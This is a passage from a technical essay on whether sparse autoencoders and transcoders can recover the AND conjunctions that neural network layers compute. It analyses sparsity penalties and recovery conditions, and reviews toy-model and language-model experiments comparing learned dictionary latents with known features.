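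The number of active latents determines whether pair or input latents are better only for SAEs that limit that number, such as a TopK SAE, which keeps the *k* most active latents and sets the others to zero. An L1 penalty depends on total activity, however many latents share it. In the dense layer with four active inputs, six pair latents firing at about 30% of their usual strength leave 7% of the squared change unexplained, while the four input latents leave 27% even at the best common strength. The six pair latents have only 10% more total activity, so an L1-trained SAE with room for every pair could still have a lower loss with pair latents at *s* = 4 if the penalty is weak.

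By the same argument about lengths, using one latent for a whole input pattern gives an even smaller L1 penalty. For three active inputs in the dense layer, one latent for that triple has a total activity of 6.3 and no error, while the three pair latents at their best common strength have a total activity of 6.8 and an error of 11%. The L1 penalty never favors splitting a pattern into parts. An SAE has to reuse atoms because it has fewer latents than there are patterns, but this is sometimes a weak constraint in small experiments. Covering all 161,700 triples would take 162 latents per neuron, and Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 256 per neuron.

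### Narrow dictionaries and uneven data

Most dictionaries will be too narrow to have a latent for every pair. If each pair latent represents only its own pair, a dictionary of 1,000 pair latents covers about a fifth of the examples with two active inputs. Explaining as much variance as 100 input latents takes about 830 pair latents in the sparse layer and about 4,250 in the dense layer, so the width at which pair latents become worthwhile depends heavily on the circuit.

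A narrow SAE can also blend features that tend to occur together. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows this with two features, where the second appeared 20% of the time when the first was present and 10% of the time when it was absent. An SAE too narrow for both mixed some of the second feature into the latent for the first when the L1 coefficient was 0.001, but not when it was 0.1. A full-width SAE learned both features correctly.

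Pairs that share an input are correlated much more strongly than this. With three active inputs, the pair (*a*, *c*) is about 17 times as likely to be active when (*a*, *b*) is active as it is overall. Blending all the pairs that contain *a* gives an input atom, spread over the neurons that read *a*. A narrow dictionary trained on the sparse layer could therefore learn latents for the inputs, even though no input on its own affects that layer.

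The number of active latents also matters. In a toy model with correlated features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that SAEs learned the true features when the average number of active latents matched the true number of active features. With too few active latents, SAEs mixed correlated features together, and with too many, they learned other mixtures. For a layer that computes conjunctions, the right number depends on which features we count. When ten inputs are active, the right number is 10 if we count the inputs and 45 if we count their pairs, so a TopK SAE set to 10 cannot represent every true conjunction with its own latent.

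When only one input is active, no neuron in the sparse layer fires, so input latents don't help a dictionary represent these examples. In the dense layer, a lone input changes every neuron, and the nearest pair atom leaves 38% of that change unexplained, so the same examples favor input latents. Once the dictionary has input latents, two of them can represent any pair with an error of 17%. Adding a dedicated pair latent can then only remove that remaining error and slightly reduce latent activity.

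A pair latent lowers the loss in proportion to how often its pair occurs. If "New" and "York" usually appear together in the data, a latent for the two is worthwhile, but a latent for a rare combination may never lower the loss enough to justify including it. Although the layer computes both conjunctions equally well, a search through the dictionary would find the first and miss the second. The absence of a pair latent is therefore weak evidence that the layer does not compute that AND.

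### A pair atom differs from the AND's readout

In the sparse layer, the pair atom and the AND's readout direction happen to be parallel, because each has equal values on the neurons that read both inputs and zeros elsewhere.

In the dense layer, the readout and the pair atom point in very different directions, with a cosine of 0.31 between them. The readout has its largest weights on class C, the smallest class, while the pair atom is largest on class A. If we used the pair atom as a readout, scaled to give 1 when both inputs are active, it would give 0 when neither is active and 0.46 when only one is. This is close to the average of the two inputs rather than their AND. The interaction δ is much closer to the readout direction, with a cosine of 0.75, but the pair atom merges δ with the two input responses.

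An SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights can use the AND's readout as a latent's encoder weights, with a negative bias as the threshold, and the pair atom as its decoder weights. In an SAE that uses the same weights for both, such as that of Cunningham and colleagues, each latent has to detect its pair along the pair atom. This can still work when two inputs are active. In the dense layer, another pair that shares one input gives 63% of the correct pair's response on average, and a threshold above that separates them. The margin becomes less reliable as more inputs interfere.

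Comparing an SAE's atoms with the directions of successful AND probes is therefore a poor test of whether the SAE found the conjunctions. Even a perfect pair dictionary would score only 0.31 on this test in the dense layer. A fairer test compares the atoms with the pair activations, compares the encoder weights with the readouts, and checks when each latent fires.

### A pair latent is not proof of an AND

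If every example has exactly two active inputs, $P_{ab}$ is also the layer's complete activation on the example where $a$ and $b$ are active. A dictionary with a latent for every pair has then memorized the data set, and it would succeed whatever the layer computes.

If a layer of 100 neurons only copies its 100 inputs, no AND is readable from it with an error below 1/4. When *a* and *b* are active, two neurons output 1. Two input latents reproduce this output exactly with a total activity of 2, while one pair latent reproduces it exactly with an activity of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. An SAE with 4,950 latents and an L1 penalty therefore has a lower loss with pair latents than with input latents. Someone who found those pair latents, each firing only for its own two inputs, might wrongly conclude that the layer computes conjunctions.

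To tell these cases apart, we can compare the pair atom with the responses to its inputs alone. In the copying layer, the two single responses add up to the pair atom exactly. In the dense layer they leave 17% of its squared length unexplained, and in the sparse layer they leave all of it unexplained. This comparison requires activations from examples where each input occurs without the other, and a data set with a fixed pair on every example has none. Varying *s* also helps, because a latent for the conjunction should keep firing for *a* and *b* when a third input is also present, but a latent for the exact pattern might not.

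### Do the published conditions for recovery hold?

Several papers prove that an SAE can recover the true features of its data under certain conditions. They all assume that activations are sums of fixed feature vectors. The inputs of these layers do not meet that assumption, because their effects are not additive. Pairs meet it exactly at *s* = 2 and approximately at *s* = 3 in the sparse layer, so it makes sense to test the conditions on pairs.

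*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves recovery when features are so rare that almost every example contains at most one, and when no two feature vectors have a positive dot product. With exactly two active inputs, every example contains exactly one pair, so the first condition holds. The second fails because activations are never negative, so any two pair atoms that share a neuron have a positive dot product. This is probably harmless for the sparse layer, because the overlaps are about 0.1 for pairs that share an input and 0.01 for others, and a small negative bias in the encoder would remove most of them. The theorem requires the second condition partly because its SAE has no biases.

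*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives less restrictive conditions. Each example may contain a fixed number of features, but their vectors must be nearly at right angles. Among the examples that contain one of the *n* features, the fraction that also contain any particular other feature must be far below $1/\sqrt n$. The paper proves that such features are identifiable up to order, scale and splitting into several similar copies. In its experiments with 256 features, three of them active, recovery fell sharply as this fraction approached $1/\sqrt n$.

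For 4,950 pairs, the threshold is 0.014. If *a* and *b* are active, a given third input *c* is also active with probability $(s-2)/(m-2)$, and the pair (*a*, *c*) is then active too.

| Active inputs | How often (*a*, *c*) accompanies (*a*, *b*) | Compared with 0.014 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Far below |
| 3 | 0.010 | Just below |
| 4 | 0.020 | Above |

So the condition holds at *s* = 2, is doubtful at *s* = 3 and fails from *s* = 4. Having more inputs does not help, because the threshold for pairs is about $\sqrt2/m$ and falls at the same rate as the probability. The ratio of the probability to the threshold therefore stays near $(s-2)/\sqrt2$. If the inputs themselves were the features, the ratio would be about $(s-1)/\sqrt m$, which shrinks as *m* grows. Conjunctions are harder to separate by this criterion because, when one is present, another that shares an input with it needs only its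 other input to be present too.

The two layers also differ in whether their pair atoms are nearly orthogonal. In the dense layer, the cosine between two pair atoms is about 0.63 if they share an input and 0.35 if they do not, even after we subtract the resting activation.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* also proves that a simplified training method finds the features, under further assumptions such as random feature vectors. It concludes that a latent tends to learn a feature that occurs somewhat less often than the latent fires, roughly one whose frequency *f* satisfies $f < \text{rate} < \sqrt f$. With three active inputs, each pair occurs on 0.06% of examples and each input on 3%, so a latent held to a firing rate of 1% would be in the range for pairs, and one held to 10% would be in the range for inputs. This is only suggestive, since pair atoms are far from independent random vectors,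 but it would be easy to test.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether two SAEs trained separately on the same data must agree, whatever the true features are. They prove that the atoms and activities nearly agree, up to order and sign, if the reconstruction error is low and three other conditions hold. Latents must occur in sufficiently varied combinations, their activities must vary continuously, and the atoms active on any two examples must together satisfy a restricted isometry property. This property means that a weighted sum of the atoms has about the squared length it would have if they were at right angles.

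Yes-or-no inputs make it harder to identify the atoms from the layer's activations. With two active inputs, the latent for a pair is either off or at one fixed value, so each combination of atoms gives a single point, and many different sets of atoms can add up to that point. If activities varied, each combination would trace out a line, plane or higher-dimensional region, which would identify the atoms. Inputs of varying strength would make the problem better posed, but the layer would then no longer compute a plain AND.

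The isometry condition has a revealing exception for pairs. In a layer that simply adds up its inputs, the pair atoms satisfy

$$P_{ab} + P_{cd} = P_{ac} + P_{bd},$$

since both sides contain each of the four inputs once. The difference between the two sides has length zero, whereas for atoms at right angles its squared length would be the sum of their four squared lengths. It is 81% of that sum in the sparse layer, but only 9% in the dense layer. When *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are all active in the dense layer, an SAE could therefore use (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), or (*a*, *c*) and (*b*, *d*), with nearly the same result. Nelson and colleagues prove that this sort of ambiguity can remain even when the dictionary itself is perfectly stable.

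They also question whether the usual encoder, a linear map followed by a thresholding step, can compute the best activities. On synthetic data with 4,096 randomly oriented features in 768 dimensions, two SAEs with such an encoder shared about half of their active latents on average, even with an activation function that allowed negative activities. A five-step encoder raised this to 99.7%, but it lowered agreement on activations from a language model. In the layers considered here, the encoder should be less of an obstacle when few inputs are active, because a linear map can already approximately read every AND.

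Low reconstruction error alone is not evidence that an SAE has recovered the true features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) shows that both SAEs and transcoders have solutions that reconstruct their targets perfectly without matching any true feature. In the layers discussed here, an SAE with 1,000 latents can reach zero error by copying the 1,000 neurons, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Only the sparsity penalty can prevent this, and a very weak penalty does little to prevent it.

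Tang and colleagues also describe points where training can stall. In their smallest example, one of two latents fires for both features while the other never fires, and no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone lowers the loss. Shi and colleagues caution that such results show failures in specific models and do not establish that every trained dictionary has them.

Training may not reach the best solution. Plascencia (2026) tested this in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, using 256 features in 64 dimensions, where some features could be present only when a "parent" feature was. The exact objective is known to merge such features in the two-feature case, but none of the 200 trained SAEs merged a pair by the paper's criterion, and none recovered the full set of features. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the fraction of latents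 active was 10 to 28 times the fraction of true features active. Training twice as long in one setting changed almost nothing.

In the settings without nesting, about eight features were active at once in only 64 dimensions, which is much more crowded than a layer of 1,000 neurons with one to three active pairs. The result therefore doesn't predict failure in the larger layer, but it does mean that any calculation of the lowest loss, including those above, has to be checked against trained SAEs.

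## What have dictionaries recovered where the true features were known?

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains an SAE on a layer known to compute ANDs or XORs and compares the latents with those functions, so the predictions above have not been tested directly. Suitable layers exist, since Newgas trained networks on Universal-AND, and Hänni and colleagues' random construction needs no training. Adler and colleagues recovered the ANDs of known Boolean formulas, but they read them from the network's weights without using a dictionary. The evidence below is indirect because the networks mostly store the known features instead of computing them, and none of the features are known to be conjunctions.

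A direct test would also need a layer where it is clear which features a dictionary should find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes an exhaustive search of one small network trained to compute XOR. The search found 59 circuits (parts of the network that account for its output) and 114,230 ways of interpreting those circuits as logical formulas. One circuit had 24 valid interpretations. Two of these build XOR from the same two gates, "not both" and "neither", but combine them differently. Knowing that a network computes XOR therefore doesn't settle which intermediate features a dictionary should find. Universal-AND is a better subject because its readout has to produce every AND separately.

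### Pair latents without a conjunction

An SAE can learn latents for pairs of features even when the network computes no conjunctions. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a 2024 post by Evan Anders and others, describes a network with four features, which we can think of as two colors and two shapes. Every example has one color and one shape, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the four features linearly into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. After training, the two colors pointed in opposite directions along one axis, and the two shapes did the same along the other. The experimenters trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations, which stored the true features but nothing computed from them.

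Most latents pointed along the diagonals, each of which represents one color combined with one shape. When the color and shape in an example had equal strengths, only one of five SAEs with the same settings found any original feature. The experimenters tried five learning rates and five L1 coefficients. With independent strengths, some pairs of these values produced SAEs that found original features, but other training runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with diagonal latents. Two extra penalties on similarity between atoms did not help either.

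The L1 penalty explains much of this. Suppose the four features lie along the axes and have equal lengths. Either four atoms along the axes or four along the diagonals can then reconstruct every activation exactly. The two dictionaries are the same size, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. For a color of strength *x* and a shape of strength *y*, the total activity is $x + y$ with atoms along the axes and $\sqrt2\,\max(x, y)$ with atoms along the diagonals. The table gives the averages calculated from these formulas.

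| Examples | Atoms along the features | Atoms along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two features, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Half with only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Three quarters with only one feature | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The penalty favors the diagonals when every example has two features, and the SAEs learned them. But the size of the advantage does not predict how well training works, since the SAEs learned the diagonals more cleanly with independent strengths, where the advantage is only 6%, than with equal strengths, where it is 29%. The last two rows are for a variant in which some examples had only a color or only a shape. By this calculation, the original features have the lower penalty once such examples make up more than about 22% of the data, but even at 75%, the SAEs only sometimes found them. One commenter pointed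 out that in the equal-strength case, few of the SAEs had come close to the lowest loss they could reach.

Ali Shehper disagreed that the SAEs had failed. A plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and the experimenters had chosen one pair arbitrarily. Since the SAE's training data contained no information about that choice, Shehper considered it a success to find four other directions. Anders replied that an SAE is meant to recover the known underlying features, so missing them is a failure. Replying to another commenter, Anders conceded that with equal strengths the true features of the data were not the ones the experimenters had intended. Anders also came to doubt that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

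Shehper's objection holds for equal strengths, where every activation lies on a diagonal. It is too strong for independent strengths, because the data then contain enough information to identify the original axes. The activations fill a square whose sides are parallel to those axes, and the two coordinates are statistically independent only along them. Independent component analysis, an older method that looks for independent directions, could in principle recover the axes, but the L1 penalty rewards something other than independence.

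The activation for a color and a shape together is exactly the sum of their separate activations, so the interaction δ is zero. The SAEs still learned latents for the pairs, so pair latents here are not evidence of an AND, as with the layer that only copies its inputs.

### Good reconstruction, missing features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested recovery with much larger dictionaries. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. These features, too, were stored. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, enough for one per true feature, and a target of 20 active latents per activation.

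The experiment compared four designs that limit activity in different ways. TopK fixes the number of active latents for each example, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

| Design | Recovered, equally common features | Recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
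| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, the three unsuccessful designs explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a feature as recovered if some dictionary atom had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When feature frequencies were uneven, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, although TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others. Explained variance therefore did not indicate how many true features a dictionary had recovered.

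This is a severe test because the space is crowded. With 20 random features active in 100 dimensions, each feature's reading is typically off by about 0.45, nearly half the strength of a typical active feature. Dozens of inactive features then have higher readings than a typical active one, so a single-step encoder often cannot select the right latents. The sparse AND layer is much less crowded when two or three of its inputs are active, so these failures do not imply that an SAE would fail there. TopK's success may also not carry over to the dense AND layer, where the cosine between two pair atoms is at least 0.35, compared with typically about 0.1 for random directions in 100 dimensions.

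All four designs recovered mainly the most common features, which suggests that they would miss most conjunctions. In the uneven data, feature frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6% of examples, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If each design had recovered features strictly in order of frequency, the three weaker designs would have found only those in at least about 3% of examples, and TopK those in at least about 0.09%. The frequency of a conjunction of two independent features is the product of their frequencies, so conjunctions of these features would occur in at most 0.4% of examples. None would reach the 3% cutoff, and only about 1% would reach TopK's.

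These cutoffs are only illustrative, because they would change with more training or less crowding, and real features are often correlated. But they agree with the earlier prediction that an SAE will tend to leave out rare pairs. In Universal-AND with uniformly random inputs, all pairs are equally common, so the task lacks one of the main obstacles to recovering conjunctions from natural data.

Better reconstruction can also accompany worse recovery. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. On average, about one feature was active at a time. Bal counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine with some atom was at least 0.9.

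| Latents allowed to fire | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The SAE that recovered everything had 34 times the reconstruction error of the SAE that recovered the least. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, recovery likewise rose from 15% to 77% as the penalty increased. When a dictionary has many more active latents than there are active features, many different sets of atoms can reconstruct the activations, so minimizing reconstruction error no longer favors the right set.

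Allowing an SAE too few active latents instead makes it mix correlated features, as *Sparse but Wrong* reports. The same mixing appeared, with somewhat more noise, when the true features had small random overlaps and the SAE had slightly too few active latents. Pairs that share an input are both correlated and overlapping, so an SAE trained on an AND layer could mix them too. Choosing the number of active latents that gives the best reconstruction is not a reliable solution, since Bal's results show that this number can be much too high.

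Bal also found atoms that matched a feature's direction but never fired when the feature was present, for 2 of 22 features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. In the well-trained SAE, this happened because the toy model stored some features in exactly opposite directions. The score ignored signs, so one atom could count as a match for both features even though it fired for only one. This cannot happen in the sparse AND layer, where activations are never negative. But in the poorly trained SAE, atoms also failed to fire because others displaced them in the TopK selection, which could happen in any layer.

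### Features that a layer computes

Results on stored features do not show whether SAEs do better or worse with features that the layer itself has computed. An older result on computed features is discouraging: according to its title, a 2024 report by Robert Huben found that SAEs recovered only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT, a network that receives a list of moves in the board game Othello. The state of a square can depend on several moves together, so the network has to compute it. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, cite the report as an example of testing with known answers.

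The *Sparse Transformer* paper (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina) introduces a small language model with known units, a five-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each word and sets the rest to zero. This makes individual neurons much easier to interpret. Given a short description of a neuron, another language model predicted whether the neuron fired on a text with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

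Each active neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the layer's 256-dimensional output. One neuron therefore computes each feature, and the output stores the features in superposition. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of the middle layer, and a transcoder to predict the same output from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active, matching the layer. For every true neuron, they found the atom closest to its output vector.

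| Measure | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, relative to the output | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average cosine with the closest atom | 0.465 | 0.709 |

If the neurons' vectors and the atoms were both random, the average cosine would be about 0.24. The SAE is therefore less than a third of the way from chance to perfect recovery, and the transcoder is a little over 60% of the way.

The true vectors can reconstruct every output exactly with eight active latents, so no dictionary of this size and sparsity has a lower error, and the SAE's loss does not explain this result. Crowding is probably not the main problem either. If the neurons' vectors were random and equally active, the typical error in reading one of them would be about 0.17, much smaller than in the 100-dimensional experiment. But real activities are uneven and correlated, which makes it harder to select the right latents.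 As in Plascencia's experiments on nested features, training reached a good reconstruction without finding the true dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's advantage to its objective. An SAE can rely on directions that happen to be convenient for reconstruction, while a transcoder has to reproduce how the layer responds to its inputs. A simpler explanation is that transcoder latents have the same form as the layer's neurons, which fire when a weighted sum of the inputs is large enough. The transcoder kept its advantage with 4 or 16 active latents and with other rules for selecting them. With 4, the cosines were 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE. But these variations change only which latents fire, and each latent is still a weighted sum followed by a cutoff, so the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

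Either explanation is mildly encouraging for conjunctions. A single latent can compute an AND just as a single neuron can, so a transcoder could represent each AND in the same form as the neurons it partly recovered here. However, training encourages this only if the output the transcoder predicts depends on that AND. The neurons in the experiment are also not known to compute ANDs. Some respond to a single word such as "for", and others to broader patterns, such as the moral at the end of a story. Each feature also has its own neuron, so the experiment does not test recovery of features that several neurons compute together.

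Another experiment in the paper comes closer to that. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense MLP layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192, reaching a relative squared error of 0.078. They then measured each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the response to a typical sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity. Sparse neurons that often fired together tended to correspond to more similar sets of dense neurons.

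This dense layer approximates the combined effect of eight times as many known units as it has neurons. It would be a good test for a dictionary, because an experimenter could compare the latents with the original 8,192 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues used the layer to study how single neurons come to respond to unrelated things, and the comparison has yet to be made. The test would probably be hard, because units that fire together overlap, and SAEs already have trouble separating correlated features whose directions don't overlap.

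### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

Hänni and colleagues proved that a random layer can make every AND readable, so the latents that an SAE finds in an untrained network are also relevant. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations passed between transformer layers in the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and in copies of them with random weights. A language model then wrote a description of each latent and used it to judge whether highlighted words in a text had activated the latent.

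In the larger models, descriptions of latents from random networks scored nearly as well as those from trained networks, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance. A latent can therefore be interpretable without representing anything the network has learned to compute.

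The latents did differ in what they responded to. In random networks, they tended to fire on one or a few particular words at every depth, whereas in trained networks, latents from later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which may mean they represent something more abstract.

The loss would lead us to expect this preference for single words. For one layer with random normal weights, zero biases and many yes-or-no inputs, we can calculate that the best input atoms explain 85% of the variance when two inputs are active at a time. This falls to 81% with three active inputs and 76% with ten. ANDs and larger combinations account for the remaining 15% to 24%. A dictionary with far fewer latents than there are pairs of inputs will therefore do best by representing the inputs. A transformer strengthens this preference, because it adds each layer's input to its output. The single layer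 is only a loose model of a random transformer, which also mixes information between words, but the calculation suggests that an SAE could miss nearly all the ANDs that a probe can read.

Heap and colleagues came close to testing this. They made artificial data from known sparse features, passed it through a random two-layer MLP, and trained SAEs on both the inputs and the outputs. With a suitable L1 coefficient and enough latents, the SAEs recovered the input features almost perfectly. They had no list of true features for the outputs and measured only how sparsely an SAE could reconstruct them. If they had used binary inputs and trained the SAE on the MLP's hidden neurons, they could have checked the latents against a complete list of ANDs.

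A largely random dictionary can be as hard to detect as a random network. In *Sanity Checks*, Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. In some of these SAEs, they forced each of the 73,728 atoms to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the chance of any atom reaching a given feature's direction is practically zero. The table compares restricted and fully trained SAEs of the BatchTopK design.

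| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent as a probe | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues found that fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing accuracy and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing, across different models, layers and kinds of restriction. They nevertheless conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. Training does improve the dictionary but, more importantly, a dictionary can score well on these tests with nearly random atoms, so a high score is weak evidence that it contains any particular feature.

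Probing accuracy would be especially misleading for conjunctions. Suppose three of a layer's 100 inputs are active at a time, and we test latents on equal numbers of examples where *a* ∧ *b* is true and randomly chosen examples where it is false. A latent that fires exactly when *a* is active is right on every true example and wrong on about 3% of the false ones, so its accuracy is about 98.5% even though it does not depend on *b*. Distinguishing it from a latent for the conjunction requires many false examples in which only one of the two inputs is active.

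## How do transcoders represent the dependence of outputs on inputs?

An SAE that recovered every conjunction would describe what a layer computes, but not how the layer computes it. To study the computation, researchers can train one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, then examine how the output latents depend on the input latents, but neither SAE represents this dependence. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. A transcoder represents the dependence in its own weights, so we can read it directly, but the layer may compute its output differently.

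### From one SAE to another

Suppose that latent *j* of the first SAE has atom $a_j$ and latent *i* of the second has encoder weights $E_i$. While latent *i* is active, a small increase in latent *j* changes it at the rate

$$\sum_{n \text{ on}} (E_i \cdot R_n)(W_n \cdot a_j),$$

where $W_n$ and $R_n$ are the input and readout weights of neuron *n*. The sum runs over every neuron that is on for the current input. Another input turns on other neurons, which can change the rate.

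The effect of one input to a conjunction depends on the other input. In Newgas's dense circuit, adding x₁ when x₂ is present raises the readout of x₁ AND x₂ from 0 to 1. When x₂ is absent, adding x₁ still changes the output of all 1,000 neurons, but the changes cancel in the readout. Measuring the effect of x₁ at only one value of x₂ would therefore show either no effect or the full effect, depending on the value chosen.

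*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* uses surnames to illustrate the problem. An experiment on one text might show that a latent for Polish surnames before the layer activates some latent after it. It would not show whether English surnames also activate that later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many texts shows the general pattern but hides the effect on any particular text.

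Training can at least reduce the number of connections. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs around MLP layers of the Pythia language models, with a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output latent changes with each input latent. With 32 latents active on each side, up to 1,024 of these rates can be nonzero for each word. Many of them were large with ordinary SAEs, but the penalty made most of them small while barely worsening reconstruction. The Jacobians were also sparser for trained language models than for copies with random weights, a difference that Heap and colleagues did not find in their scores for descriptions of latents.

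The Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested large ones. They lowered an input latent by 1, where the typical value was 2.5, and compared the resulting change in an output latent with the change predicted from the Jacobian. The two nearly agreed for 97.7% of pairs of latents, and Farnik and colleagues conclude that the map is mostly linear.

This doesn't rule out conjunctions. When x₂ is 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is linear in x₁ between 0 and 1. Removing x₁ lowers the output by exactly the amount the slope predicts, so a perfect AND would pass the test. A function can be linear in each input separately and still depend on their product. An experimenter has to change two inputs together to detect that dependence.

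### A transcoder latent as an AND gate

A single transcoder latent can compute an AND the way a single neuron does, with weights of 1 on two inputs and a bias of −1. If the inputs are directions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ in a shared space, the latent's encoder weights are $\phi_1 + \phi_2$. Its atom is the vector that the layer adds to its output when both inputs are present.

Connections between transcoders in different layers are equally explicit. If an earlier latent has activity *c* and atom *a*, and a later latent has encoder weights *E*, the earlier one directly contributes

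$$c\,(a \cdot E)$$

to the later one's input at the same word. Only *c* depends on the text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* uses this to study a connection in general, from the weights alone.

A latent's bias matters as much as its connections. A latent for the AND of two features and a latent for their sum can have the same input weights and differ only in their bias, which is −1 for the AND and 0 for the sum. A diagram that shows only the connections would not distinguish them.

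With 100 inputs, a transcoder needs 4,950 such latents to cover every pair, which is the plain design again, with a separate gate for each pair. It could instead copy the layer's 1,000 neurons exactly, since its latents have the same form as the neurons. But with three active inputs, the copy would have about 28 active latents for the sparse random layer and about 420 for the dense circuit, compared with three for the separate gates. If the transcoder is wide enough, the sparsity penalty therefore favors the separate gates, even though the layer doesn't have them.

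Both layers share neurons between ANDs, so intervening on them has different effects from intervening on the gates. Deleting a gate removes only one AND, whereas deleting a neuron from the sparse layer lowers the readings of about 50 ANDs, each by about a tenth of the reading's value when the AND is true.

The gates' outputs can also differ from the layer's when inputs are between 0 and 1. The table shows the value read out for an AND when only its two inputs are active, at equal strength.

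| Strength of both inputs | AND gate | Sparse layer | Dense layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate matches the sparse layer across the whole input range, because that layer's neurons have the same weights and bias on the two inputs. It matches the dense layer only when both inputs are 0 or 1, so a transcoder trained only on Boolean inputs would have no data to detect the difference.

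Perfect gates would also fail to reproduce the layer's errors, which can dominate the training loss. Suppose three inputs are active in the dense circuit and its readout averages over the four classes of neurons. Three outputs are then near 1 and 4,947 are near 0. The errors in the small outputs are typically about 0.1, but together they make up about 95% of the output's squared length. One hundred input latents could account for roughly 70% of the output's variance, although none of them computes an AND. Pair latents could account for more, but only if their atoms included each pair's interference as well as its AND. A trained readout would probably have smaller errors, but the transcoder would still have to reproduce them, even though we would call them noise.

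Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs and transcoders in a setting where each true feature had its own neuron, so they could not test whether a transcoder replaces shared neurons with separate gates.

### A latent for a repeated example

A transcoder can also learn an AND gate for a layer that computes no conjunctions. Olah built an example in August 2025 from a layer that outputs the absolute value of each input. Unlike the network that Elhage and colleagues trained, this layer had the two neurons it needed for each input. Olah tested whether a transcoder trained on the layer would recover those neurons.

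It did so when the inputs were independent, each usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Olah used a penalty based on tanh, which levels off as a latent's activity grows and so comes closer to counting active latents. With an L1 penalty, the transcoders learned duplicate latents and were generally messier.

Olah then replaced 5% of the examples with a single repeated one, *p*, in which the first three inputs were 1 and the rest 0. The layer stayed the same. The transcoder now learned an additional latent of the form

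$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

which fires on the repeated example and outputs the right answer for it. If λ is 1 and *b* is 2, the ReLU is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, exactly the gate for a three-way AND. The latents for the three separate inputs remained, but their weights had shifted so that they no longer fired on *p*.

This happens because the new latent reduces the number of active latents. A copy of the layer's neurons needs three active latents on *p*, whereas the new latent is enough by itself. Across many training runs, the new latent's strength depended on the product of two training settings, neither of which is a property of the layer: how often the example was repeated and how heavily the loss penalized activity.

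The repeated combination is common in the data, but the layer does no special computation for it, as with the SAE that learned pair latents for a layer that only copies its inputs. Text contains many repeated combinations, including stock phrases, boilerplate and quotations. A language model may well have memorized some of them, in which case a latent for the whole phrase could be correct. The latent's shape does not show whether the model has memorized the phrase or the phrase is only common in the data.

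### Matching the Jacobian

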